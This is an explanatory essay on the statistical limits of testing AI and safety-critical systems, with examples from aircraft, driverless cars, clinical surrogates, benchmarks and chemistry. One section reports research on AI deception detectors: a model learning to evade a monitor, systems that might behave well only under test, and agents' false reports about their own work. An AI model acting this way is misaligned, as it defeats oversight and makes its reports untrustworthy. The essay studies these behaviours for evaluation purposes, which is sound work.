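Many large test sets consist of variations on a much smaller number of situations, such as frames from the same video, rewordings of the same prompt or radiographs of one welder's work. If a model handles one of them correctly, it will probably handle the rest, so the later ones add less evidence. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If the cases come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the *effective sample size* is

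n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a test set has 3,000 prompts, made by rewording each of 100 prompts 30 times. If results within each group of rewordings have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 3,000 / 15.5, or about 194. A test with no failures then bounds the failure rate at roughly 1.5%, instead of the 0.1% for 3,000 independent tests. If the correlation is 1, there are only 100 independent tests and the bound is 3%. The tester can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. Without other evidence, it is prudent to assume that the number of independent tests equals the number of groups.

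### The classic limits

Developers of aircraft software faced these limits decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Such a strict requirement is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and the system is likely to be one of many on board.

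Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

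They then considered whether a *reliability growth model* could replace some of the testing. Such a model extrapolates the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs. One program in an earlier experiment failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was removed and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate. Because rarer bugs take longer to find, finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

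A language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce, so an evaluator can sometimes calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer to a prompt, even when the answer is far too unlikely to appear in a few runs. The evaluator can measure how the highest such probability rises as the number of prompts grows from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, then extend the trend to the millions of prompts the model will receive in use. This gets much more information from each prompt than counting failures does. But it only works if the trend continues and the tested prompts resemble the later ones, and the evaluator can't confirm either from a clean test record.

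Prior knowledge is another possible substitute for testing. Littlewood and Strigini start from a formal version of complete ignorance about a program's failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it needs a billion failure-free hours of testing. An evaluator who starts with more optimistic beliefs needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one example, an evaluator who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours essentially has to believe the program is that reliable before the test begins.

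A good record with earlier products doesn't help much either. If all ten products built with a development method met their requirements, the same statistical approach gives the next one an 11/12 chance of meeting its requirement, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure.

Engineers also try to reach low failure rates by multiplying the rates of two systems that must both fail to cause a disaster. If the systems fail independently and each fails on one case in 10,000, both will fail together on one in 100 million. Both 1993 papers reject the assumption of independence for separately written programs. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail on the same input. Anyone who plans to have a second AI model check the first should measure how often they fail together, which takes even more testing because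 joint failures are rarer than single ones.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that the lowest failure rate testing can support depends on the system and the available evidence, and changes with technology. Faster computers, for instance, have made very large simulated tests practical, although the tester then has to trust the simulator and whatever decides which outputs are correct. Littlewood and Strigini deny having said that testing can never support a failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, though these results are sometimes read that way.

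Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that makes one decision a day needs only 1.3 years of testing to reach the one-in-a-billion level, if a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second. They exclude such systems because flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second. But many proxy models make decisions infrequently and run quickly. For these, the main obstacle is getting enough cases with trusted answers.

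The National Academies note that a 5% error rate is considered excellent on ImageNet, while critical subsystems may need failure rates below one in a billion. They consider it essentially impossible to close that gap through statistical learning alone, and conclude that designers must build systems that tolerate substantial perception errors.

### From 1.3 million to 271 million driverless miles

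The best-known version of the argument concerns cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, matching that rate with 95% confidence takes

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

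without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, about 64 million miles would do. One death during the test would raise the 95% figure to about 435 million, and two would raise it to about 580 million.

Measuring the death rate takes more driving than putting a limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20% would require a fleet to drive until it had been involved in about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

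Google's project became Waymo, a driverless taxi company whose cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports that over those miles its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on similar streets in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about 3 such crashes for Waymo, compared with 58 for human drivers. The exact 95% interval for a count of 3 is about 0.6 to 8.8. If the human figure is right, the true reduction is therefore between about 85% and 99%, which chance can't plausibly explain.

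The figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because its cars had none in either city. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about 10 over the same distance. A record of zero crashes is compatible with an expected count of up to 3, so the reduction there is at least 70%. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about 2, so even a fleet with a crash rate 50% above theirs could have had none.

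The data also don't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. The mileage is almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their calculation assumes no deaths and uses a national rate for all roads and all vehicles, including trucks and motorcycles. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it counts them together with serious injuries. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and the cities have little snow.

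Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software versions. It correctly argues that splitting them would weaken the statistics and that recent miles dominate the total. But approving next month's software requires evidence about that version, and a good average over past versions provides it only to the extent that the new one resembles them. Waymo acknowledges this and uses a separate process to approve new releases.

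Some of the other objections seem weaker. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' argument that comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. But in a study Waymo cites of insurance claims over 25 million miles, the reduction in injury claims was 90% against recent cars and 92% against all cars, so the age of the human fleet explains very little of the reduction. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without this adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

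*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, found a smaller effect in the same direction. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS researchers read the crash reports and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they don't have to publish their mileage.

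### Combining many predictions with a few trusted labels

A taxi company learns about its crashes whether it wants to or not. An AI company that wants to know how often its agent breaks a safety rule has to pay people to read the transcripts. A second AI model, an *AI judge*, can read them cheaply but makes mistakes. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. It takes the judge's average verdict on a large number of unlabelled cases and adds the judge's average error on a small number of labelled ones:

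estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

Here f is the judge's verdict, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The first average covers N unlabelled cases x̃ⱼ, and the second covers n cases xᵢ with trusted answers yᵢ.

Suppose the judge flags violations in 6% of 10,000 runs. People then read another 500 runs, chosen at random from the same source. The judge flags 35 violations in these, of which 4 are false alarms, and misses 12 real ones. People find 43 violations, 8 more than the judge, so on this sample the judge underestimates the violation rate by 8/500, or 1.6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 6% + 1.6% = 7.6%.

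| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone, 10,000 runs | 6.0% | ±0.5 points |
| Human labels alone, 500 runs | 8.6% | ±2.5 points |
| Prediction-powered, both together | 7.6% | ±1.6 points |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval can't be trusted because it ignores the judge's mistakes. The combined estimate is about as precise as 1,100 human labels would be. It is also unbiased however poor the judge is, because the second average removes, in expectation, whatever the judge adds to the first. A poor judge widens the interval, and can even make it wider than the one from human labels alone. The labelled runs must be a random sample of the same population. If people label only the runs that look interesting, the correction will be wrong unless the calculation accounts for how they chose.

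This works well for violations that happen 8% of the time, but much less well for rare ones. Suppose the judge finds no violations in the 10,000 runs, and people find none in the 500 they label. The estimate is then zero, and the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, even though, by the rule of three, the judge could still be missing violations in up to 0.6% of runs. That is the same limit the 500 human labels would give without the judge. To support a much lower limit, the company needs more trusted labels or separate evidence that the judge rarely misses a violation.

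### Ranges with a guaranteed hit rate

A user can't tell from an average failure rate how far to trust the model on a particular case. *Split conformal prediction* puts a range around each prediction, and the ranges contain the true answer at a rate the user chooses in advance. For example, the user of a model that forecasts river levels could choose ranges that contain the true level 90% of the time.

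1. Set aside n cases with known answers that played no part in building the model. These are the *calibration cases*. Here there are 99.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each of them.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 99 cases this is the 90th. Say it is 40 centimetres.
4. For each new forecast, give a range of 40 centimetres either side. A forecast of 3.1 metres becomes 2.7 to 3.5 metres.

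The guarantee needs no assumptions about the river or the quality of the model. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true level. A bad model's ranges also contain the true level 90% of the time, but they are too wide to be useful. For a model that classifies welds, the same procedure gives a list of possible labels instead of a range, and an inspector could look at every weld whose list contains more than one label.

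The procedure can also set an alarm threshold. Zhang and colleagues' test of a probe for false reports included 37 such reports. If a company set the threshold at the lowest score among 37 reports like these, a new false report from the same source would have at most a 1 in 38 chance of scoring below it. This figure is lower than the limit of about 8% that the rule of three gives for 37 clean tests, even though the evidence is the same, because it is an average over all the sets of 37 reports the company might have drawn. An unlucky set could give a threshold that misses far more. The forecasting example has the same weakness. With 99 calibration cases, the true hit rate could easily be 87% or 93%.

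Guaranteeing a high hit rate also requires many calibration cases. A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999, and with exactly 999, the largest error among them sets the width of every range. With fewer, the procedure can only return a range that includes every possible value.

For safety decisions, the more serious limitation is that the guarantee holds only on average across new cases. If 5% of days bring floods, the ranges could contain the true level on about 95% of ordinary days and on no flood days, and the overall rate would still be 90%. The guarantee can also fail among cases selected because of the model's output. A forecaster can calibrate flood days separately, which restores the guarantee for floods as a group, but the number of past floods limits the hit rate the forecaster can guarantee. With 50 past floods, the highest is 98%.

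## Whether the score measures what the decision depends on

Most of the calculations so far have treated the recorded answer for each reference case, its *label*, as correct. But a label may record something other than the target. *Under-reliance or misalignment?* (Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, 2022) describes a tool that helps social workers judge which children are at risk of abuse. Much abuse is never discovered, so the tool instead predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, which official records do show.

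Suppose 50 out of 1,000 children suffer serious abuse. Of these, 30 enter foster care, and so do 20 children who have suffered none. A model that predicts every placement correctly gets a perfect score but misses 20 of the 50 abused children. Testing it on another 100,000 children would reduce the uncertainty in its score but leave that 40% miss rate unchanged. Social workers also sometimes overrule such a model because they are thinking about a child's immediate safety, and judging their decisions by foster placements would count some correct ones as mistakes.

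### The heart-rhythm trial

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints In Clinical Trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) distinguishes direct measures of how patients feel, function and survive from indirect ones, such as laboratory results and scans. An indirect measure that replaces a direct one in a trial is a *surrogate endpoint*. Surrogates are attractive mainly because they give results sooner, since it can take years for enough patients to die to show whether a drug saves lives.

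People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and certain drugs suppress the extra beats. As the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) explains, nobody knew whether this reduced the risk of death. The trial randomly gave either a drug or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, had died, or 8.3%, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, or 3.5% (NEJM Journal Watch (1991)). Doctors who went by their patients' heart traces would have thought these two drugs were working, even though the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

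*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went on to apply the trial's result to kinds of heart disease that the trial did not cover. Evidence that a surrogate fails, like evidence that it works, is specific to the group of patients studied.

### Why correlation is not enough

In the year of that first report, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate is valid if a test for an effect of treatment on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. In simplified form, the main conditions are

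P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

The second condition requires that the surrogate carry some information about the outcome. The first, which is much harder to meet, requires that patients with the same surrogate value have the same prospects whether or not they were treated, so the whole effect of the treatment shows up in the surrogate. Extra heartbeats met the second condition but not the first. Flecainide must have been harming patients in some way that a count of extra beats did not show.

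*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for people planning trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. One reason is that estimating how much of a treatment's effect passes through the surrogate requires untestable assumptions.

It is more practical to ask separately whether the surrogate predicts the outcome in individual patients and whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) shows how different the answers can be for breast cancer patients who take drugs before surgery. Patients whose surgery finds no remaining tumour go on to relapse or die at 0.44 times the rate of the others. But in 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the share of patients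 with no remaining tumour explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapses and deaths (R² = 0.03, 95% interval 0 to 0.25).

One explanation is that patients with milder disease tend to respond well to drugs and also to live longer, so response and survival are correlated even if improving response doesn't extend survival. A treatment can also have a lethal side effect that the surrogate doesn't measure. Doctors also react to the surrogate, and if they treat patients who still have a tumour more aggressively after surgery, those patients may survive as long as the rest. Guerdan and colleagues describe something similar in child welfare, where an investigation may bring a family help that prevents the abuse. The records then show no harm to a child who was in danger.

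Surrogate measures can predict the outcome of interest well. In one type of early breast cancer, treatments' effects on how long patients stayed free of disease predicted their effects on survival, with an R² of 0.85 across eight trials. Buyse and colleagues estimate that using this surrogate could halve the wait for a trial's result.

An ordinary test set for a proxy model shows only that individual cases with high scores are more often positive. That may be enough for sorting cases, provided the labels are right. But a company that uses the score to compare two ways of training an AI system needs to know whether the training method that lowers the score also lowers the real rate of bad behaviour.

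### Labels for deception

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue that nobody has a measure of deception by AI systems equivalent to counting deaths in medicine. They focus on *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Such a system might behave perfectly whenever it was tested, so a detector that could read its intent from its activations would be very valuable. To measure a detector's accuracy, an evaluator needs some transcripts that are definitely strategic deception and others that are definitely honest. Smith and colleagues find that the labels in existing collections are in doubt for three reasons.

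Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex rather than a plan to influence what someone thinks. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been concealing its reasons, or it might have picked up a habit of writing harshly about certain nationalities. Because the summaries look the same in both cases, telling them apart would take further experiments, such as changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it.

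A model that gives false answers may be playing a role rather than trying to deceive. One prompt in MASK, a widely used honesty test, casts the model as a secret service agent. The US president asks the agent about a security breach that the agent has a reason to hide. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own steady voice before assuring the president that all was well. MASK would label this dishonest, but an actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to fool the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use, all but one rated most of MASK far less plausible than prompts from real users. Asking the question may have caused the doubt, so this evidence is only suggestive.

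The prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues count a model as having a belief if assuming it has one helps predict its behaviour. They told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. An evaluator who knows that the model is Gemini would label "I am Qwen" a lie. If the prompt changed the belief, the statement is an honest mistake, and a good detector should not flag it.

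### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and think that each is useful but insufficient.

| Workaround | What it offers | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Detect any statement the model believes to be false, whatever the intent | Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception | The evaluator still has to establish what the model believes, and decide whether fiction counts |
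| Take labels from the reasoning that the model writes before it answers | A written plan to deceive leaves little room for doubt | Deception without a written plan gets the label "honest" |
| Train a model to lie, or to hold a known false belief | The evaluator chooses what to teach | The lie may be a reflex, and the belief may not have taken hold |
| Study deception in realistic tasks | A model's actions can contradict its words | There are more rival explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings |
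| Rely on detectors built from simple cases to work on harder ones | This may turn out to be true | Nobody can check it without examples of the harder cases |

Using the written reasoning would give a perfect score to a detector that merely picked up talk of deceiving people. That detector would miss any model that planned without writing the plan down, which more capable models may well be able to do. Using the written reasoning is still probably the most tempting of these options, because the most sophisticated deception that Smith and colleagues knew of in late 2025 came with a written plan.

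The last workaround is the most likely to make the problem seem overstated. Methods that work on simple cases often carry over to harder ones, and Smith and colleagues don't predict that detectors will fail to. They argue that a company would need evidence that a detector carries over before doing something as costly as withdrawing a model because of an alarm, and that it can't get this evidence without examples of strategic deception.

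A high score on current test sets shows that a detector can separate transcripts that people have labelled deceptive from ones they have labelled honest. Many of the deceptive transcripts contain role-play, trained responses or obedience to an instruction, so the score does not show how often the detector would catch a model that was trying to mislead its developer. An alarm is a good reason to read the transcript, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model is honest.

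This criticism is much weaker when the decision does not depend on intent. Zhang and colleagues tested a probe for detecting an agent's false reports about its own work. If an agent reports that it sent an email and the log shows that it didn't, the report is false whether or not the agent intended to mislead anyone, and a person can check it. Smith and colleagues accept that such specific, checkable targets are useful, although success on them would provide little evidence about strategic deception. They also hope that realistic agent tasks will provide better examples, because a model has more opportunities in those tasks to act on what it believes.

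### Written biology tests and laboratory work

AI companies and governments want to know whether language models could help untrained people do dangerous biological work. The usual evidence comes from written tests, on which leading models outperform experts. These tests don't directly measure how much more a novice can do in a laboratory with a model's help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this directly. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five practical tasks. Of these, 77 had access to leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff assessing the results did not know which group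 a sample came from.

The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results for all five tasks and estimated that a model's help makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The people with language models tended to get further, and their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

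Novices taking written tests gain much more from the same kind of help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on written questions and computer exercises from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with access (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests don't measure hands-on skill, and that novices may not know how to get good answers from a model or recognise bad ones. The second study somewhat supports the first explanation, since its novices got many correct answers from the models. But the two studies used different people and different tasks, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

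The trial does not rule out that language models helped. Its planners had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval for the main outcome includes both a large reduction and a large increase, though a fivefold increase would be hard to reconcile with these results.

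The models also date from mid-2025. Much stronger ones have appeared since, and people have become more practised at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and it would be reckless to clear a model released in late 2026 based on it. The reason for doubting the written score still applies, though. We can't tell from a newer model's higher score alone whether it would give novices far more help in the laboratory or only a little more.

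The mismatch matters less when a developer responds to a high score on a written test by adding safeguards. If the score exaggerates the danger, some of those safeguards will be unnecessary. The risk is greater when a developer treats a low score as reassurance, because a score that understates the danger would leave a dangerous model without protection.

### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to decide whether a model has solved each of 500 programming problems from real projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, and many of those tests rejected correct solutions. One problem's tests required a specific function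 name that its description never mentioned.

Even if every problem outside the audit were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified* and now marks the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, which can raise their scores without improving their ability. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July after finding that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too (OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

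### Checking the link between score and target

An evaluator can check how well a score tracks its target without measuring the target in every case. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is a good example.

The evaluator first defines the target as something people can observe. "Good at programming" is too vague. METR chose whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's change to its code. For a medical model, the target might be whether a patient survives for five years, and for an AI agent, whether its report matches the log of what it did. If two people who understand the target could disagree about whether it occurred in a given case, the definition probably needs more work.

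The next step is to measure the target directly in a small sample. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and had them review 296 changes written by five AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one. To check how reliable the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore count as reaching 50% of the human standard.

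After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Some had poor style, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem. METR points out that the models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after getting comments. The gap therefore doesn't show how well the models could do if they were able to revise their work.

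The sample should include cases the score rejects as well as cases it accepts. METR mostly assumed that maintainers would also reject changes that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 problems and found one where a valid change had failed the tests. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for one in 27 runs from about 0.1% to 19%, so the check is reassuring but not conclusive. OpenAI's audit is another reason for caution. However, it concentrated on problems that a model often failed, and code that works may still not be good enough for a maintainer to accept.

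The final step is to test whether changes in the score track changes in the target. This is the question about treatment effects that Buyse and colleagues ask of surrogates. The evaluator makes several comparisons, for example between successive versions of a model or between different training methods, and records the change in both quantities each time. A simple way to relate them is

change in target = a + b × change in score

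If b is clearly positive, a is close to zero and the individual comparisons lie near the line, a rise in the score is a fairly reliable sign that the target has risen too. In the equivalent comparison in CAST, the score improved greatly but the target got much worse.

METR's data on five models show that the benchmark score is too high, but not whether the gap between the score and the acceptance rate is growing. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

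The link between a proxy and the outcome it stands for can weaken over time. In advanced bowel cancer, the time before the disease got worse was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with a treatment-level R² of 0.98 across ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues say one reason such links weaken is that patients can receive a growing number of effective treatments after their disease gets worse. A new training method could similarly weaken the link for an AI system, so the evaluator should take a fresh sample of direct measurements after any major change.

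For strategic deception, the check can't go beyond the sampling step because nobody can yet supply the direct measurements. An evaluator can instead narrow the claim to something people can check, such as false reports, and look for other protection against the deception this leaves out.

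## How accuracy falls as cases become less like the reference data

A company can test a model against the right target, with correct labels and plenty of cases, and still learn little about how it will do on unfamiliar cases. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage, 2024) describes a model used in vaccine production at GSK, a pharmaceutical company. The model predicts how much vaccine a batch will yield from the temperature, pressure and dissolved oxygen recorded by sensors in the fermenters. If the raw materials or equipment change, a new batch may be unlike any the model was trained on, and overestimating its yield could leave the company short of vaccine.

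A model's *applicability domain* is the range of inputs for which users can rely on its tested accuracy. Evaluators have to find this range by testing because they can't determine it by inspecting the model.

### Drawing the boundary

The usual procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a measure of how far a case is from the training data.
2. Calculate that distance for every test case.
3. Sort the test cases into bins by distance.
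4. Plot the error rate in each bin, with its uncertainty.
5. Set a cut-off where the error becomes too high for the decision, and check it on fresh cases.
6. In use, refuse to give a prediction for anything beyond the cut-off, or escalate the case to a person or a direct measurement.

Suppose the factory can tolerate bad predictions for up to 5% of batches, and its tests come out like this:

| Distance from past batches | Test batches | Bad predictions | Highest rate the test can't rule out (95% confidence) |
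|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 400 | 8 (2%) | 3.6% |
| Middle | 150 | 6 (4%) | almost 8% |
| Far | 20 | 0 | 14% |

The model made no errors on the far batches, but there are so few of them that the true error rate could be well over 5%. In the middle bin, the observed error rate is acceptable, but the upper limit on the true rate is too high. A cautious factory would therefore put the cut-off at the end of the near bin and measure the yield of all other batches directly. If future batches resemble the test set, that would mean measuring 30% of them, which is expensive. More tests on middle batches might well allow the factory to move the cut-off further out.

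The far end of the curve is nearly always the least certain part, because the available data contain few unfamiliar cases. As Khurshid and colleagues stress, distance tracks accuracy only on average, and some cases inside the boundary will have larger errors than some outside it. No distance cut-off will catch a case that is close to the training data but belongs to a rare class on which the model does badly.

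The idea became established in chemistry, among people who use a substance's molecular structure to predict whether it is toxic. Many industrial chemicals harm fish in much the same way, and a model trained on those can badly underestimate the toxicity of a chemical that reacts with living tissue. In 2004 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted five principles for validating such models for regulatory use, one of which calls for a defined domain of applicability. Khurshid and colleagues credit Sushko and colleagues with the more general term *distance to models*, which covers any quantity that rises as a model's expected accuracy falls, even if it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

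### Ways to measure distance

The simplest measure is the distance from a new case to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Each case is a list of numbers, such as a temperature and a pressure, which the evaluator rescales so that no one unit dominates the distance. Khurshid and colleagues use the five nearest neighbours. With only one, a single odd training case can make a whole region look familiar. Suppose the factory has run 200 batches at about 37°C and one at 42°C. A new batch at 42°C has a neighbour at distance zero, so the one-neighbour measure rates it as familiar as a batch at 37°C.

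*Kernel density* avoids this by taking account of how many training cases are nearby. The evaluator places a small bump on each of the n training cases xᵢ and adds up the bumps at the new case x:

density(x) = (1/n) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

K is the shape of the bump, which is highest at the centre, and h sets its width. In the factory example, the density at 42°C is about 200 times lower than at 37°C. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends this measure for models that predict the properties of materials. It points out that drawing a boundary around all the training data, another common method, can enclose large empty regions. For example, if the training cases lie on a circle, this method counts everything in the middle as familiar.

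Schultz and colleagues found no generally accepted definition of being outside a model's domain, so they tested their measure, low density, against four. A material could count as outside because it was chemically unlike the training materials, because the model's error on it was large, because errors were large across a group of similar cases, or because the model's estimates of its own uncertainty were wrong. Low density was associated with all four for most of the data sets and models they examined. The uncertainty result matters in practice because users most need error bars for low-density cases, where they are least reliable.

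Nearest-neighbour distance and kernel density use only the inputs, while model-based measures also use what the model does with them. An evaluator can train several models on random samples of the same data and see how much their predictions for a new case differ. In a *Bayesian neural network*, each internal weight is a range of possible values instead of a single number, so the evaluator can run one network many times and measure the spread of its predictions.

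| Measure | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | The new case and the closest training cases | A few odd training cases can make a region look familiar |
| Kernel density | The new case and all training cases, with nearby ones counting most | Depends on the width of the bumps, and works poorly with very many inputs |
| Spread of predictions | The outputs of several models, or several runs of one | Models trained on the same data can agree on the same wrong answer |

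Khurshid and colleagues compared eight measures on seven kinds of model and five public data sets. They consider model-based measures more powerful, and their Bayesian network did best. There is good reason to expect this, because a model may be insensitive to some differences between cases and very sensitive to others, and a measure based only on inputs doesn't account for this. But the data sets covered subjects such as house prices, wine and shellfish, so the comparison does not show which measure would work best for a fermenter.

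### Runs N' Poses

Many drugs are small molecules, called *ligands*, that fit into a pocket on a protein. A ligand's *pose* is its position and orientation in the pocket. A *co-folding model* predicts the protein's shape and the ligand's pose together. The best-known co-folding model is AlphaFold 3, a successor to the protein model described earlier.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, has 2,600 measured structures, all released after the models' training cutoff of 30 September 2021. Each model made 25 predictions per structure, and the main results use the one with the highest confidence score. A prediction succeeds if the ligand is on average within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its measured position and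 the distances between ligand and protein are accurate.

The similarity measure multiplies how much a ligand's pose overlaps with that of a ligand in the training data, in both volume and chemical features, by how much of the pocket the two structures share. For example, a 70% overlap in a pocket that is 80% shared gives a similarity of 56%. Each structure's score is its similarity to its closest match in the training data.

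All four models did worse as similarity fell. Innovations in Pharmaceutical Technology's *Co-Folding Models* describes the decline as nearly linear, with success falling to about 20% for the most novel poses. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, reran some of the models on the least similar structures. AlphaFold 3 succeeded for 28.9% of the 90 ligands and Protenix for 21.1%.

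Škrinjar and colleagues tested an older, physics-based program on the same structures, giving it the measured shape of each protein and the location of the pocket. It did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar structures don't seem to be physically harder. The benchmark includes 171 structures of one coronavirus protein and 136 of one family of enzymes, but this repetition doesn't explain the decline in accuracy, because the same trend appears when each cluster of similar structures counts only once.

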